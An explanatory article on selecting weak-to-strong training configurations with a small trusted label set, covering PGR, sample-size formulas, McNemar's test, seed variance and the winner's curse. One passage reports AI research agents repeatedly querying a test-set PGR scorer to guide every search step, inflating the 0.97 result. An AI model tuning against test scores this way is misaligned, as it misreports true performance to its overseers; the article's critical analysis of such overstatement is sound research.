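# Choosing weak-to-strong training configurations with a small set of trusted labels

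## What is being chosen, and why does the choice need trusted labels?

Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable AI model, the student, with labels from a less capable source, the weak supervisor, which may be a smaller model or a person. Researchers study this because people may come to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Using a small model to label data for a large one lets researchers measure a version of that problem today.

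Developers who train a strong student on a weak supervisor's labels have to choose many settings, including the learning rate, the loss function and when to stop. Some settings produce a far better student than others. The weak supervisor's labels are a poor guide to which settings are best, because some of the labels are wrong and the student may have learned the same mistakes. Developers can instead compare settings using a set of trusted labels, usually from experts, that they treat as ground truth. Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so the set will be small, and it matters a good deal how small it can be.

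### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using datasets whose correct answers they already knew. For a typical language task, they followed these steps.

1. They split the dataset in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the correct answers of the first half. This model was the weak supervisor.
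2. They ran the supervisor on the second half. Its predictions, mistakes included, became the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone. This was the student.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, roughly what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its labels.

They then scored the models against ground truth on separate test items. The tasks were 22 language datasets converted to yes/no questions, a set of chess puzzles, and the comparison data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies people will prefer.

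To put the result on one scale, they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 70% of the test items correctly, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. The PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half of the gap. The PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling.

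On a single task, the supervisor and the ceiling usually stay the same for every student under comparison, so ranking students by PGR is the same as ranking them by accuracy. The ranking therefore doesn't require a ceiling model, which nobody can train for a task where correct answers are scarce. The ceiling does sometimes change. Burns and colleagues recomputed it when they added a stage of fine-tuning that also helped the ceiling model. PGR also magnifies small differences when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. In the example, one point of accuracy adds 0.05 to PGR, but with a ceiling of 75% it would add 0.2.

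The training method made a large difference in these experiments. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain fine-tuning recovered about 25% of the gap on the median language task. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss, which pushes the student towards its own predictions even where they differ from the weak labels, raised that to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the same loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Bootstrapping, in which each model in a chain of increasing size labels data for the next, helped on chess, gave only small gains on language tasks and did not improve reward models. No method was best in every setting, so a developer has to choose again for each new task.

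### What a configuration contains

The choice is among configurations, each a complete training recipe with a method, hyperparameters, random seed and stopping point. The confidence loss alone has several settings. Burns and colleagues gradually raised the weight on the student's own predictions over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They also ran preliminary tests of about ten other kinds of method, including discarding the labels the supervisor was least confident about, stronger weight decay, averaging the student's weights over training, and rephrasing the inputs. Most helped little or not at all, though Burns and colleagues note that they did not tune each one optimally.

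The stopping point belongs on the list because a training run saves a series of versions of the model, called checkpoints, and someone has to choose which one to keep. A run with ten checkpoints therefore produces ten candidates. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, describes a common form of early stopping that makes this choice by training for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data) and then returning the version with the lowest validation error.

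Five learning rates and four loss functions make 20 training runs, and ten checkpoints from each run make 200 candidates. Training each combination with three random seeds would make 600. Saving checkpoints adds almost no computing time to a run, so a team can end up with hundreds of candidates without planning a large search.

The choice of checkpoint matters in weak-to-strong training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw its true performance rise and then fall well before the end of a single epoch, as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues) also reports strong students overfitting to wrong labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with abundant data, a student stopped early fits every correctly labeled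 training item and none of the mislabeled ones. On yes/no questions, this means the student answers the mislabeled items correctly.

### Why the weak labels cannot make the choice

Suppose a weak supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A student that copies it exactly agrees with all 100 weak labels but is only 70% accurate. A better student keeps the 70 correct answers and fixes ten of the mistakes, so it is 80% accurate but agrees with only 90 weak labels. A perfect student agrees with only 70. Ranking the three by agreement with the weak labels therefore reverses their order by accuracy. Real students do not copy the supervisor this faithfully, and weak labels carry some information about which student is better, but scoring on them rewards a student for repeating the supervisor's errors and penalizes it for correcting them.

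Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a cleverer analysis of unlabeled data cannot, in general, replace trusted labels. They construct two possible worlds with the same inputs, the same two weak supervisors and the same two students, one trained on each supervisor's labels. Every observable prediction is identical in both worlds, and only the true answers differ. Their definitions imply that the first student has a mean squared error of 4.25 in one world and 8.25 in the other, while the second student has the same two errors the other way round. Without any true answers, a developer cannot tell which student to keep. The proof covers linear learners with squared loss, and fine-tuning a language model is not linear. But the underlying point does not depend on linearity, because the true answers can change while every prediction stays the same.

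More encouragingly, Li and Cai also find that, in their setting, the number of clean labels needed to choose how to weight the supervisors depends on how many relevant differences between the candidate students the unlabeled data leave unresolved. There are always fewer of these differences than supervisors, and their number doesn't depend on the size of the student's internal representation. This gives some reason to hope that choosing among students takes far fewer labels than training one.

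### How published work has used ground truth

Burns and colleagues report that they evaluated students against ground truth "many times" while iterating on methods, but held out GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. According to the appendix, they tuned their methods' hyperparameters only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets. Ground truth thus helped to shape the methods, and the held-out model and tasks served as a check on whether the methods worked elsewhere. A rise in median PGR from 25% to nearly 80% with GPT-4 as the student is hard to attribute to lucky tuning on smaller models, but a difference of a few points would deserve more suspicion.

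For the main language results, they stopped training based on validation accuracy measured against weak labels, not ground truth. They did not stop early for chess or reward models, which they trained for five epochs and one epoch respectively. They stopped by ground truth, which they call "cheating", only in a separate analysis to measure how much a perfect choice of checkpoint would have gained. On language tasks it raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the final checkpoint and by 10 points over stopping on weak labels, so stopping on weak labels captured roughly a third of the available improvement. On reward models the gain over the final checkpoint was about 5 points.

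Burns and colleagues warn that their best test accuracies may be slightly overstated, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to include some luck. The gain from choosing a checkpoint carefully is also smaller with a more robust training method. With a large gap between supervisor and student, ground-truth stopping beat weak-label stopping by about 15 points of PGR under plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 under the confidence loss, which overfits less.

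Burns and colleagues conclude that using ground-truth labels to decide when to stop training is not a valid method. They are right within their analogy, which imitates a future in which nobody has correct answers. But if experts can establish the answers to a few hundred items, even at great expense, it is legitimate to use those labels to decide when to stop. It is unclear how much of the 10-point gain would remain if the stopping point were chosen using a small sample instead of a full test set.

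EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It trained the supervisor on ground-truth labels and the student on the supervisor's predictions, used a further set of those weak predictions to decide when to stop, and used ground truth again only for the test set. This stopping rule is essentially the one Burns and colleagues used for language tasks. But the EleutherAI researchers then compared loss functions and other variations by their test results, so their judgment of which method was better did depend on ground truth. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the comparison was largely inconclusive, with p = 0.135 on a one-sided paired t-test.

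Other researchers avoid the choice by keeping settings fixed. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the default hyperparameters from OpenAI's published code and keeps its own four parameters at the same values in all experiments. This prevents the authors from picking a flattering setting for each dataset. However, the results still depend on how the defaults were chosen, perhaps using ground truth, and settings that suited one family of models may not suit the Qwen models in the new experiments.

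At the other extreme, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) describes a large automated search by nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers removed all labels from the agents' working environment, but let the agents submit predictions to a remote service as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time. After 800 cumulative hours, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat preference task. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods. The agents could not train on the test labels, but they used scores computed from those labels to guide every step of the search, down to the choice of random seed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

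For that reason, 0.97 is better read as the top score from a search than as a measurement of how well the winning configuration performs. Wen and colleagues tested two of the discovered methods on mathematics and coding data. One worked on both, and the other failed on coding. Because they allowed new hyperparameter tuning on those datasets, this tested the methods and not the exact configurations that had won on chat. Another of the agents' ideas, tried in Anthropic's production training with Claude Sonnet 4.0, gave a half-point improvement, which Wen and colleagues consider within the noise.

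Researchers who study noisy labels in medical imaging report results in a way that would prevent some of the confusion. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) gives three accuracies for each method: the best test accuracy at any epoch, the average test accuracy over the last few epochs, and the test accuracy at the epoch that scored highest on noisy validation labels. Only the third reflects a choice of epoch that a practitioner could make without clean labels.

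### Training, selection and confirmation

All these experiments use ground truth for several purposes, and the numbers are hard to interpret unless one distinguishes those purposes. A developer with a small set of trusted labels can use them for training, selection or confirmation.

Training on the labels changes the student itself. In one version of this, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the large model on weak labels, then used ground truth labels to fit a linear classifier to its internal activations. The classifier's average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original model and 82% for full fine-tuning on ground truth.

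In selection, the developer uses the labels only to compare finished students, scoring each one on a selection set and keeping the one that does best. The developer wants the student with the highest true accuracy, meaning accuracy over the whole population of items, but the selection set gives only an estimate of it.

After choosing a configuration, the developer scores it on a confirmation set, whose labels were not used in any decision, to find out how good it is. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows this order in a study of ordinary fine-tuning. It varies the number of validation examples available for picking a checkpoint, holds the training run and the candidates constant, and fixes each choice before using the independent test items.

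Using the same expert labels to train a student, choose between configurations and evaluate the chosen one would bias the results. A student tends to do well on items it trained on, and the winner of a comparison tends to look better than it is on the items used to choose it. Each expert label can therefore serve only one of these purposes, which leaves fewer labels for the others.

EleutherAI's researchers end by saying that people who supervise superhuman models will need their own "validation set", with a signal more reliable than naive human judgment, but they do not say how large it should be. A team with 200 candidates and money for a few hundred expert answers needs to know how many trusted labels it takes before the candidate with the best score is likely to be one of the best in true accuracy.

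## How many labels does it take to tell which of two configurations is better?

The number of labels needed to tell which of two configurations is better depends on how far apart they are in true accuracy, how often their predictions differ, and whether the developer scores both on the same items.

### The error in one score

Suppose a student's true accuracy is 80% and a developer scores it on 100 items drawn at random. The score will depend partly on which items came up. For a student with true accuracy $p$ scored on $n$ items, the standard error, which is the typical size of this random error, is

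$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a student with a true accuracy of 80%, scored on 100 labels, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so this student will usually score between 72% and 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, so it falls to 2 points with 400 labels and 1 point with 1,600.

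The formula assumes that the items are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that it can greatly understate the standard error when items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times what the formula gives. About a ninth as many independent questions would give the same error. If a team pays experts to answer ten questions on each of 30 documents, it may therefore learn much less than it would from 300 independent labels.

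The error in PGR is the error in accuracy divided by the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 90%, an error of 4 points in accuracy is an error of 0.2 in PGR, so a student with a true PGR of 0.5 could easily score 0.3 or 0.7. With a gap of 10 points, the same error is 0.4 in PGR. These figures treat the accuracies of the supervisor and the ceiling as known. If the developer estimates each from its own sample of 100 items, the standard error in the 20-point case rises from 0.20 to about 0.24. When there is almost no gap, PGR becomes meaningless. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its PGR results because the supervisor, student and ceiling all performed almost perfectly on them.

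Since PGR and accuracy normally rank students in the same order, the rest of this section works in accuracy.

### Scoring both configurations on the same items

Suppose configuration A has a true accuracy of 82% and configuration B has 80%. If the developer scores each on a separate sample of 100 items, both scores contain random error, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} \approx 0.055$$

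This is 5.5 points, nearly three times the gap the developer is trying to detect. A gets the higher score only about 64% of the time.

Scoring A and B on the same items works better than scoring them on separate ones. If the sample contains many hard items, both scores fall and the difference between them changes little. Only items that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. On yes/no questions, these are the items on which A and B disagree. With more than two possible answers, A and B can also give different wrong answers, and those items don't affect the difference.

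To find the standard error, let $d$ be 1 on an item that only A gets right, −1 on an item that only B gets right, and 0 otherwise. The average of $d$ over the whole population is the gap in true accuracy, $\delta$. Its square, $d^2$, is 1 on every disagreement and 0 elsewhere, so the average of $d^2$ is the disagreement rate, $q$. The variance per item is the average of the square minus the square of the average:

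$$\text{Var}(d) = q - \delta^2, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q - \delta^2}{n}}$$

A given gap between two configurations is easier to detect when they disagree less often. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same expression to compare different instructions for the same language model, and reports measured variances per item from about 0.03 to 0.2. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models and finds that the variance for a pair is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of them. At 80% accuracy this is 0.16, which corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 16%.

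Two students that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same weak labels will probably disagree less than two unrelated models. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes twelve closely related fine-tuning runs. All twelve were right on 92.0% of the test items and all twelve were wrong on 1.8%, so no two could differ on more than 6.2%. But changing the loss function or the training method may alter many more answers than changing the seed.

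Developers don't have to guess the disagreement rate. They can run both students on unlabeled items and count the different answers, which costs no expert time and tells them roughly how many labels the comparison will need. (They can also save money by having experts label only the disagreements.)

### A worked example

Suppose A and B have true accuracies of 82% and 80% and disagree on 10% of yes/no items. Since A is 2 points better, only A must be right on 6% of items and only B on 4%. Both are right on 76% and both are wrong on 14%.

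With 100 shared labels, the developer should expect about ten disagreements, which would split 6 to 4 in A's favor on average. The variance per item is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.0996 / 100), or about 3.2 points. The 2-point gap is 0.63 standard errors, so under a normal approximation A has about a 74% chance of scoring higher. More exactly, A leads in about 68% of samples, ties in about 11% and trails in about 21%, so the 74% figure applies if the developer settles ties with a coin toss.

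To rank the two correctly 95% of the time, the gap has to be 1.645 standard errors. Solving for the number of labels gives

$$n = \frac{1.645^2\,(q - \delta^2)}{\delta^2} = \frac{2.706 \times 0.0996}{0.0004} \approx 670$$

With separate samples, the same calculation gives about 2,080 labels for each configuration, or 4,160 in total. Sharing the items cuts the number of labels by a factor of six. A factor of two comes from using every label twice, and the rest comes from A and B tending to make the same mistakes.

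A 2-point gap in accuracy is realistic. Burns and colleagues gained 0.1 of PGR by using ground truth instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training, which would be 2 points of accuracy on a task with a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling. If the checkpoints chosen by the two stopping rules disagreed on 10% of items, it would take about 670 trusted labels to tell reliably which was better.

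The table gives the number of labels needed to rank two configurations correctly 95% of the time. The last column assumes that the worse configuration is 80% accurate.

| Gap in true accuracy | Shared items, 5% disagreement | Shared items, 10% disagreement | Shared items, 20% disagreement | Separate samples, labels for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,350 | 2,700 | 5,410 | 8,490 |
| 2 points | 340 | 670 | 1,350 | 2,080 |
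| 3 points | 150 | 300 | 600 | 910 |
| 5 points | 50 | 110 | 210 | 310 |

Doubling the disagreement rate roughly doubles the number of labels needed, while halving the gap roughly quadruples it. The smallest numbers in the table are rough because the normal approximation is poor when there are few disagreements.

Large differences take few labels to detect. The confidence loss's best gain in median PGR is about 0.55, which would be 11 points of accuracy on a task with the same 20-point gap. About 40 shared labels would be enough to detect that difference, even if the two students disagreed on 20% of items. A few hundred trusted labels can identify a much better method, but they can't reliably show which of two good learning rates is better when their accuracies differ by a point.

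### McNemar's test

Ranking two configurations correctly is a weaker goal than showing that one is better. Suppose A and B disagree on ten items and A is right on six of them. If their true accuracies were equal, each disagreement would be as likely to favor A as B. A would then be right on at least six of the ten 38% of the time, so a 6–4 split is very weak evidence that A is better. This is the exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test. A would have to be right on at least nine of the ten for the probability to fall below the conventional 5% threshold.

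With 670 labels, a typical result in the worked example is about 40 disagreements in A's favor and 27 in B's. McNemar's test gives that split a p-value of about 0.07. So a sample large enough to rank the pair correctly 95% of the time will often not produce a statistically significant result.

Miller gives a formula for planning a comparison that should reach significance. For two students that always give the same answer to the same item, it becomes

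$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(q - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The worked example then requires about 1,950 labels, nearly three times as many as ranking does. Miller's example, with a gap of 3 points and a variance of 1/9, requires 969 questions for the test but only about 330 to rank the pair correctly 95% of the time.

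A developer choosing between two students that cost the same to run should keep the one that is ahead, even at 6–4, unless other evidence favors its rival. Waiting for significance would mean choosing on some other basis. But a researcher who wants to publish a claim that one method beats another, or a company that would have to rebuild a production system to switch, should ask for stronger evidence. Hu and Tang also point out that the test's error rate holds only for a single candidate fixed in advance and scored on fresh items, so it doesn't apply to the winner of a comparison among several candidates.

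McNemar's test counts wins regardless of their size. This is fine for individual items, which contribute equally to accuracy, but less appropriate for comparisons across datasets. The confidence loss won on 16 of EleutherAI's 21 datasets. If wins and losses were equally likely, it would win at least that many only about 1% of the time. But the t-test, which uses the size of each difference, was inconclusive, as was a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the differences' ranks (p = 0.079).

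Software can do these calculations, but the user has to check its assumptions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library whose standard sample-size formula assumes that the two models' results are independent. For the worked example, a formula of this kind gives a sample size of about 6,000 items. The library also offers a simulation in which the same items are difficult for both models, which is the better choice when they answer the same questions.

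So far, the students have always given the same answer to the same item, but many language models choose their words partly at random and may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A developer can reduce this noise without collecting more labels by averaging several attempts at each item. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten attempts per question instead of using one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang's example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where averaging lowers the difference needed for statistical significance from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

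### Two runs of the same recipe

Training is also random. The seed usually determines the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights, so two runs of the same configuration may produce students with different true accuracies. More trusted labels make the estimate of each student's accuracy more precise, but they don't reduce the variation between runs.

Changing only the training seed can shift a model's score by several points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, with only the seed differing between runs. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 items. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from a change in data or recipe, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down. The low-scoring run often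 failed to give its answer in the requested format, so its score may reflect an occasional training failure rather than ordinary variation. With only three runs, the standard deviation of 4.4 points is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Other studies of fine-tuning have found both large and small differences between seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five seeds on standard language tasks and reports variances equivalent to standard deviations of about 4.3 points on RTE, a test of logical entailment, and 3.6 on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with three seeds. The standard deviation was between 0.2 and 1.0 points on mathematics problems and between 0.9 and 2.5 on difficult science questions, depending on how long training had run.

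Weak-to-strong results can also vary with the supervisor's seed. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained 20 weak supervisors that differed only in their seeds. The supervisors' performance varied much more on data unlike their training data than on familiar data. Better supervisors also tended to produce better students, so a comparison between two methods that uses only one supervisor may come out differently with another supervisor trained the same way from a different seed.

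Students trained with different seeds can get different scores even if their true accuracy is the same. If two equally accurate students disagree on a share $q$ of items, their scores on a set of $n$ items will vary with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{q/(2n)}$. With 10% disagreement and 500 items, this is 1 point. This effect could explain most of the variation in the mathematics scores for Qwen3-14B, but the 7.7-point range in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment is too large for it to explain.

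Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) tested whether the training seeds that gave the most accurate image classifiers on one set of test images also did well on another. The average run was 94.42% accurate and some seeds scored above 95%, but accuracy on the two sets was barely correlated, at only 3.1% according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). The 2026 paper's own experiments measured a different property, whether one can prove that small changes to an image will not alter the model's answer, and found correlations of 96.3% and 45.5%. Wang tested pairs of language models trained with different seeds and also got mixed results. The number of pairs that differed significantly was higher than chance would predict on one question-answering benchmark and lower than chance would predict on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

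### When to average over seeds

Whether to average over seeds depends on what the developer will use. If the developer will deploy one of the students already trained, each seed is a separate configuration. Each student's true accuracy is fixed, so the label counts in the table apply without any allowance for training noise. Choosing between seeds is worthwhile when one run has gone badly wrong. If two runs differ by 7.7 points and disagree on 15% of items, about 65 shared labels are enough to identify the better one 95% of the time. If the runs are as similar as Jordan's, the choice makes almost no difference.

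If the developer is choosing a recipe to use again, perhaps with new weak labels or a larger student, what matters is the recipe's average accuracy over seeds. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true accuracy across the seeds of each recipe. When the developer trains each recipe $S$ times and scores every run on the same $n$ labels, the variance of the measured difference is at most about

$$\frac{2\tau^2}{S} + \frac{q - \delta^2}{n}$$

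*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in simulated grid worlds, uses a fuller version of this formula to plan how many seeds to train. More labels shrink only the second term. In the worked example, where the recipe gap is 2 points, if $\tau$ is 1 point, a developer with one seed of each recipe and 670 labels picks the better recipe about 86% of the time, rather than 95%. Unlimited labels would raise this only to about 92%. Training three seeds of each recipe raises it to at least 91% with the same 670 labels, and to over 99% with unlimited labels.

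If results vary across seeds as much as they did for Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the number of runs becomes a bigger problem than the number of labels. They calculate that detecting a difference of 6.3 points with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. Ranking the recipes correctly 95% of the time would take fewer, about 3 seeds per recipe for the larger difference and 11 for the smaller, but few teams can train a large student even 11 times for every recipe they want to try.

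Both recipes should use the same list of seeds, since runs with the same data order may share some random variation. *A Unified Per-Token Gating Family for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) repeated nine comparisons that stood out in a single-seed sweep, using three seeds for each and retraining both sides every time. So few runs can't support strong claims. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) notes that with five pairs of runs, a two-sided Wilcoxon test can't reach p < 0.05 even if every pair favors the same recipe.

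A developer can also average the students' predictions instead of their scores. The AI agents that Wen and colleagues studied found a method that trains students with 16 different seeds and combines their outputs into a single answer. A developer should score the combined model as one configuration. In an extreme case, the agents instead treated each seed as a configuration, kept the model with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. That score is weak evidence of how well the recipe would do on another run.

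## What goes wrong when the best of many configurations is picked?

Suppose a developer has 20 students, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on the same 100 trusted labels. The scores will differ by chance. If each pair of students disagrees on about 18% of items, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points above the average. The developer will think one student is about 86% accurate, but on new items it will do no better than the rest.

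Each of the 20 scores is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples of items would equal the student's true accuracy. Picking the highest score introduces bias. On any sample, the top score is at least as high as the score of the truly best student, and it is higher whenever another student beats that score by luck. Averaged over samples, the top score therefore exceeds the best student's true accuracy. Since the winner's true accuracy is at most the best student's, the top score overstates the winner's accuracy on average. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, since the maximum is a convex function.

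Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The same effect occurs when companies test changes to a website and launch the ones that did best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measured effects of launched changes are often too high and their confidence intervals invalid.

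### Overstatement and regret

A developer who picks the configuration with the highest score can misjudge its accuracy and can also miss a better configuration. The first error is overstatement, the chosen configuration's score minus its true accuracy. The second is regret, the true accuracy of the best available configuration minus that of the chosen one.

With 20 equally accurate students, the winning score is 5.6 points too high, but there is no regret because no other choice would have been better. Regret can also occur without overstatement. A developer might use the default settings without trying others and score the resulting student on 100 labels. That score is unbiased, but if another configuration would have been 4 points more accurate, the regret is 4 points. A confirmation set gives an unbiased score for the winner, which removes the overstatement from the final report but does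 not reduce regret.

Smith and Winkler also calculated the expected disappointment, their term for overstatement, for three options with evenly spaced true values and errors that again have a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. Across these cases, the probability of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%. The figures are from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which corrects a simulation mistake that made the 2006 paper understate the expected disappointment.

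Regret, by contrast, is zero when the options are equal, because the choice doesn't matter. With a spacing of 1, the analyst chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses at least 1 with each mistake, so the average regret is at least 0.27. With a spacing of 3, mistakes are so rare that average regret falls to about 0.05. Regret is therefore highest when the differences are large enough to matter but too small to measure reliably.

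### The Gaussian selection model

A simple model gives the size of both problems. Suppose there are $K$ configurations whose true accuracies follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The score of configuration $k$ is

$$x_k = a_k + c + \eta_k$$

where $a_k$ is its true accuracy, $c$ is an error that all the configurations share, and $\eta_k$ is an idiosyncratic error with standard deviation $e$ that belongs to that configuration alone. Hu and Tang use this model for rewritten instructions, adapting results that go back to research on animal breeding.

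The shared error comes from scoring every configuration on the same items. It moves all the scores up or down together, as in a comparison of two configurations, so it doesn't affect their ranking or their distances from the average score. Only the real differences and the idiosyncratic errors spread the scores out, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$.

Let $\kappa_K$ be the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.75 for 200, so it grows slowly. The winner's expected advantage over the average score is

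$$\text{measured advantage} = \kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

Only part of that advantage is real. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from differences in true accuracy:

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

With normal distributions, a configuration that scores $d$ points above average is, on average, truly $r \times d$ points above average. The winner's true advantage is therefore $r$ times its measured advantage, which simplifies to $\kappa_K s\sqrt{r}$. A developer who knew every true accuracy would pick a configuration $\kappa_K s$ above average. Subtracting gives

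$$\text{overstatement} = (1-r)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{regret} = \kappa_K s\,(1-\sqrt{r})$$

The developer can estimate $e$ with the same formula as for students trained with different seeds, $e \approx \sqrt{q/(2n)}$, where $q$ is the disagreement rate and $n$ is the number of labels.

### A running example

Suppose 20 configurations have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and pairs of them disagree on about 18% of items. With 100 labels, $e$ is √(0.18 / 200) = 0.03, or 3 points, and the reliability is 4 / (4 + 9) = 0.31. The configuration with the highest measured accuracy appears to be 1.87 × √13 = 6.7 points above average but is actually 2.1 points above. The truly best configuration is 3.7 points above average, so the regret is about 1.7 points.

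With 400 labels, $e$ halves to 1.5 points and the reliability rises to 0.64. The winner now scores 4.7 points above average, but its true accuracy is 3.0 points above, so the regret is about 0.7. The extra 300 labels lower the winning score by 2 points and raise the winner's true accuracy by almost 1 point.

The table adds a larger search and a case where all configurations are equally accurate. Its entries are averages in percentage points, which I calculated before rounding.

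| Configurations | Spread $s$ | Labels | Measured advantage | True advantage | Best available | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 100 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2 | 400 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 2 | 100 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 8.2 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 | 0 |

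Berman and colleagues link overstatement and regret through the gap between the winner's score and the true accuracy of the best configuration. Regret always equals overstatement minus this gap. In the first row of the table, the gap is 6.7 − 3.7 = 3.0 points, so regret is 4.7 − 3.0 = 1.7 points.

For a given amount of noise, regret under this model is highest when $s$ is about 0.8 × $e$, and it is then about 0.3 × $\kappa_K$ × $e$. For 20 configurations and 100 labels, this maximum is 1.7 points, so the example is close to the worst case.

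Shared error does not affect regret, but it affects the score the developer reports. For a student with 80% accuracy and 100 labels, the standard error of a single score is 4 points. An idiosyncratic error of 3 points leaves about 2.6 points for the shared error, since 3² + 2.6² is close to 4². The shared error averages zero across fresh selection sets, so the expected overstatement is still 4.7 points. However, an unusually easy sample could add several points to the overstatement, and a hard one could cancel most of it.

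### Does a wider search help?

With 100 labels, going from 20 to 200 configurations raises the winner's true advantage from 2.1 points to 3.0, about as much as collecting 300 more labels would. It also raises the overstatement in the winner's score from 4.7 points to 6.9. The gain in true advantage is probably smaller in practice, because many of the 200 may be checkpoints from the same few runs, with similar true accuracies and similar errors.

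The model also assumes that the extra configurations are as good on average as the original ones. Suppose a developer has a sensible default and tries 20 unusual alternatives that are 5 points worse on average, again with a spread of 2 points and scored on 100 labels. At least one alternative will outscore the default about two times in three. The top-scoring alternative is then nearly 3 points worse than the default on average, so the developer would have done better not to search.

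Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found this kind of failure in real datasets. They trained two versions of a classifier called kernel ridge regression, one with a single scale setting for all input features and one with a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one by making all its settings equal, so with perfect selection it could never do worse. They chose the settings by minimizing an error estimated by leaving out each training item in turn.

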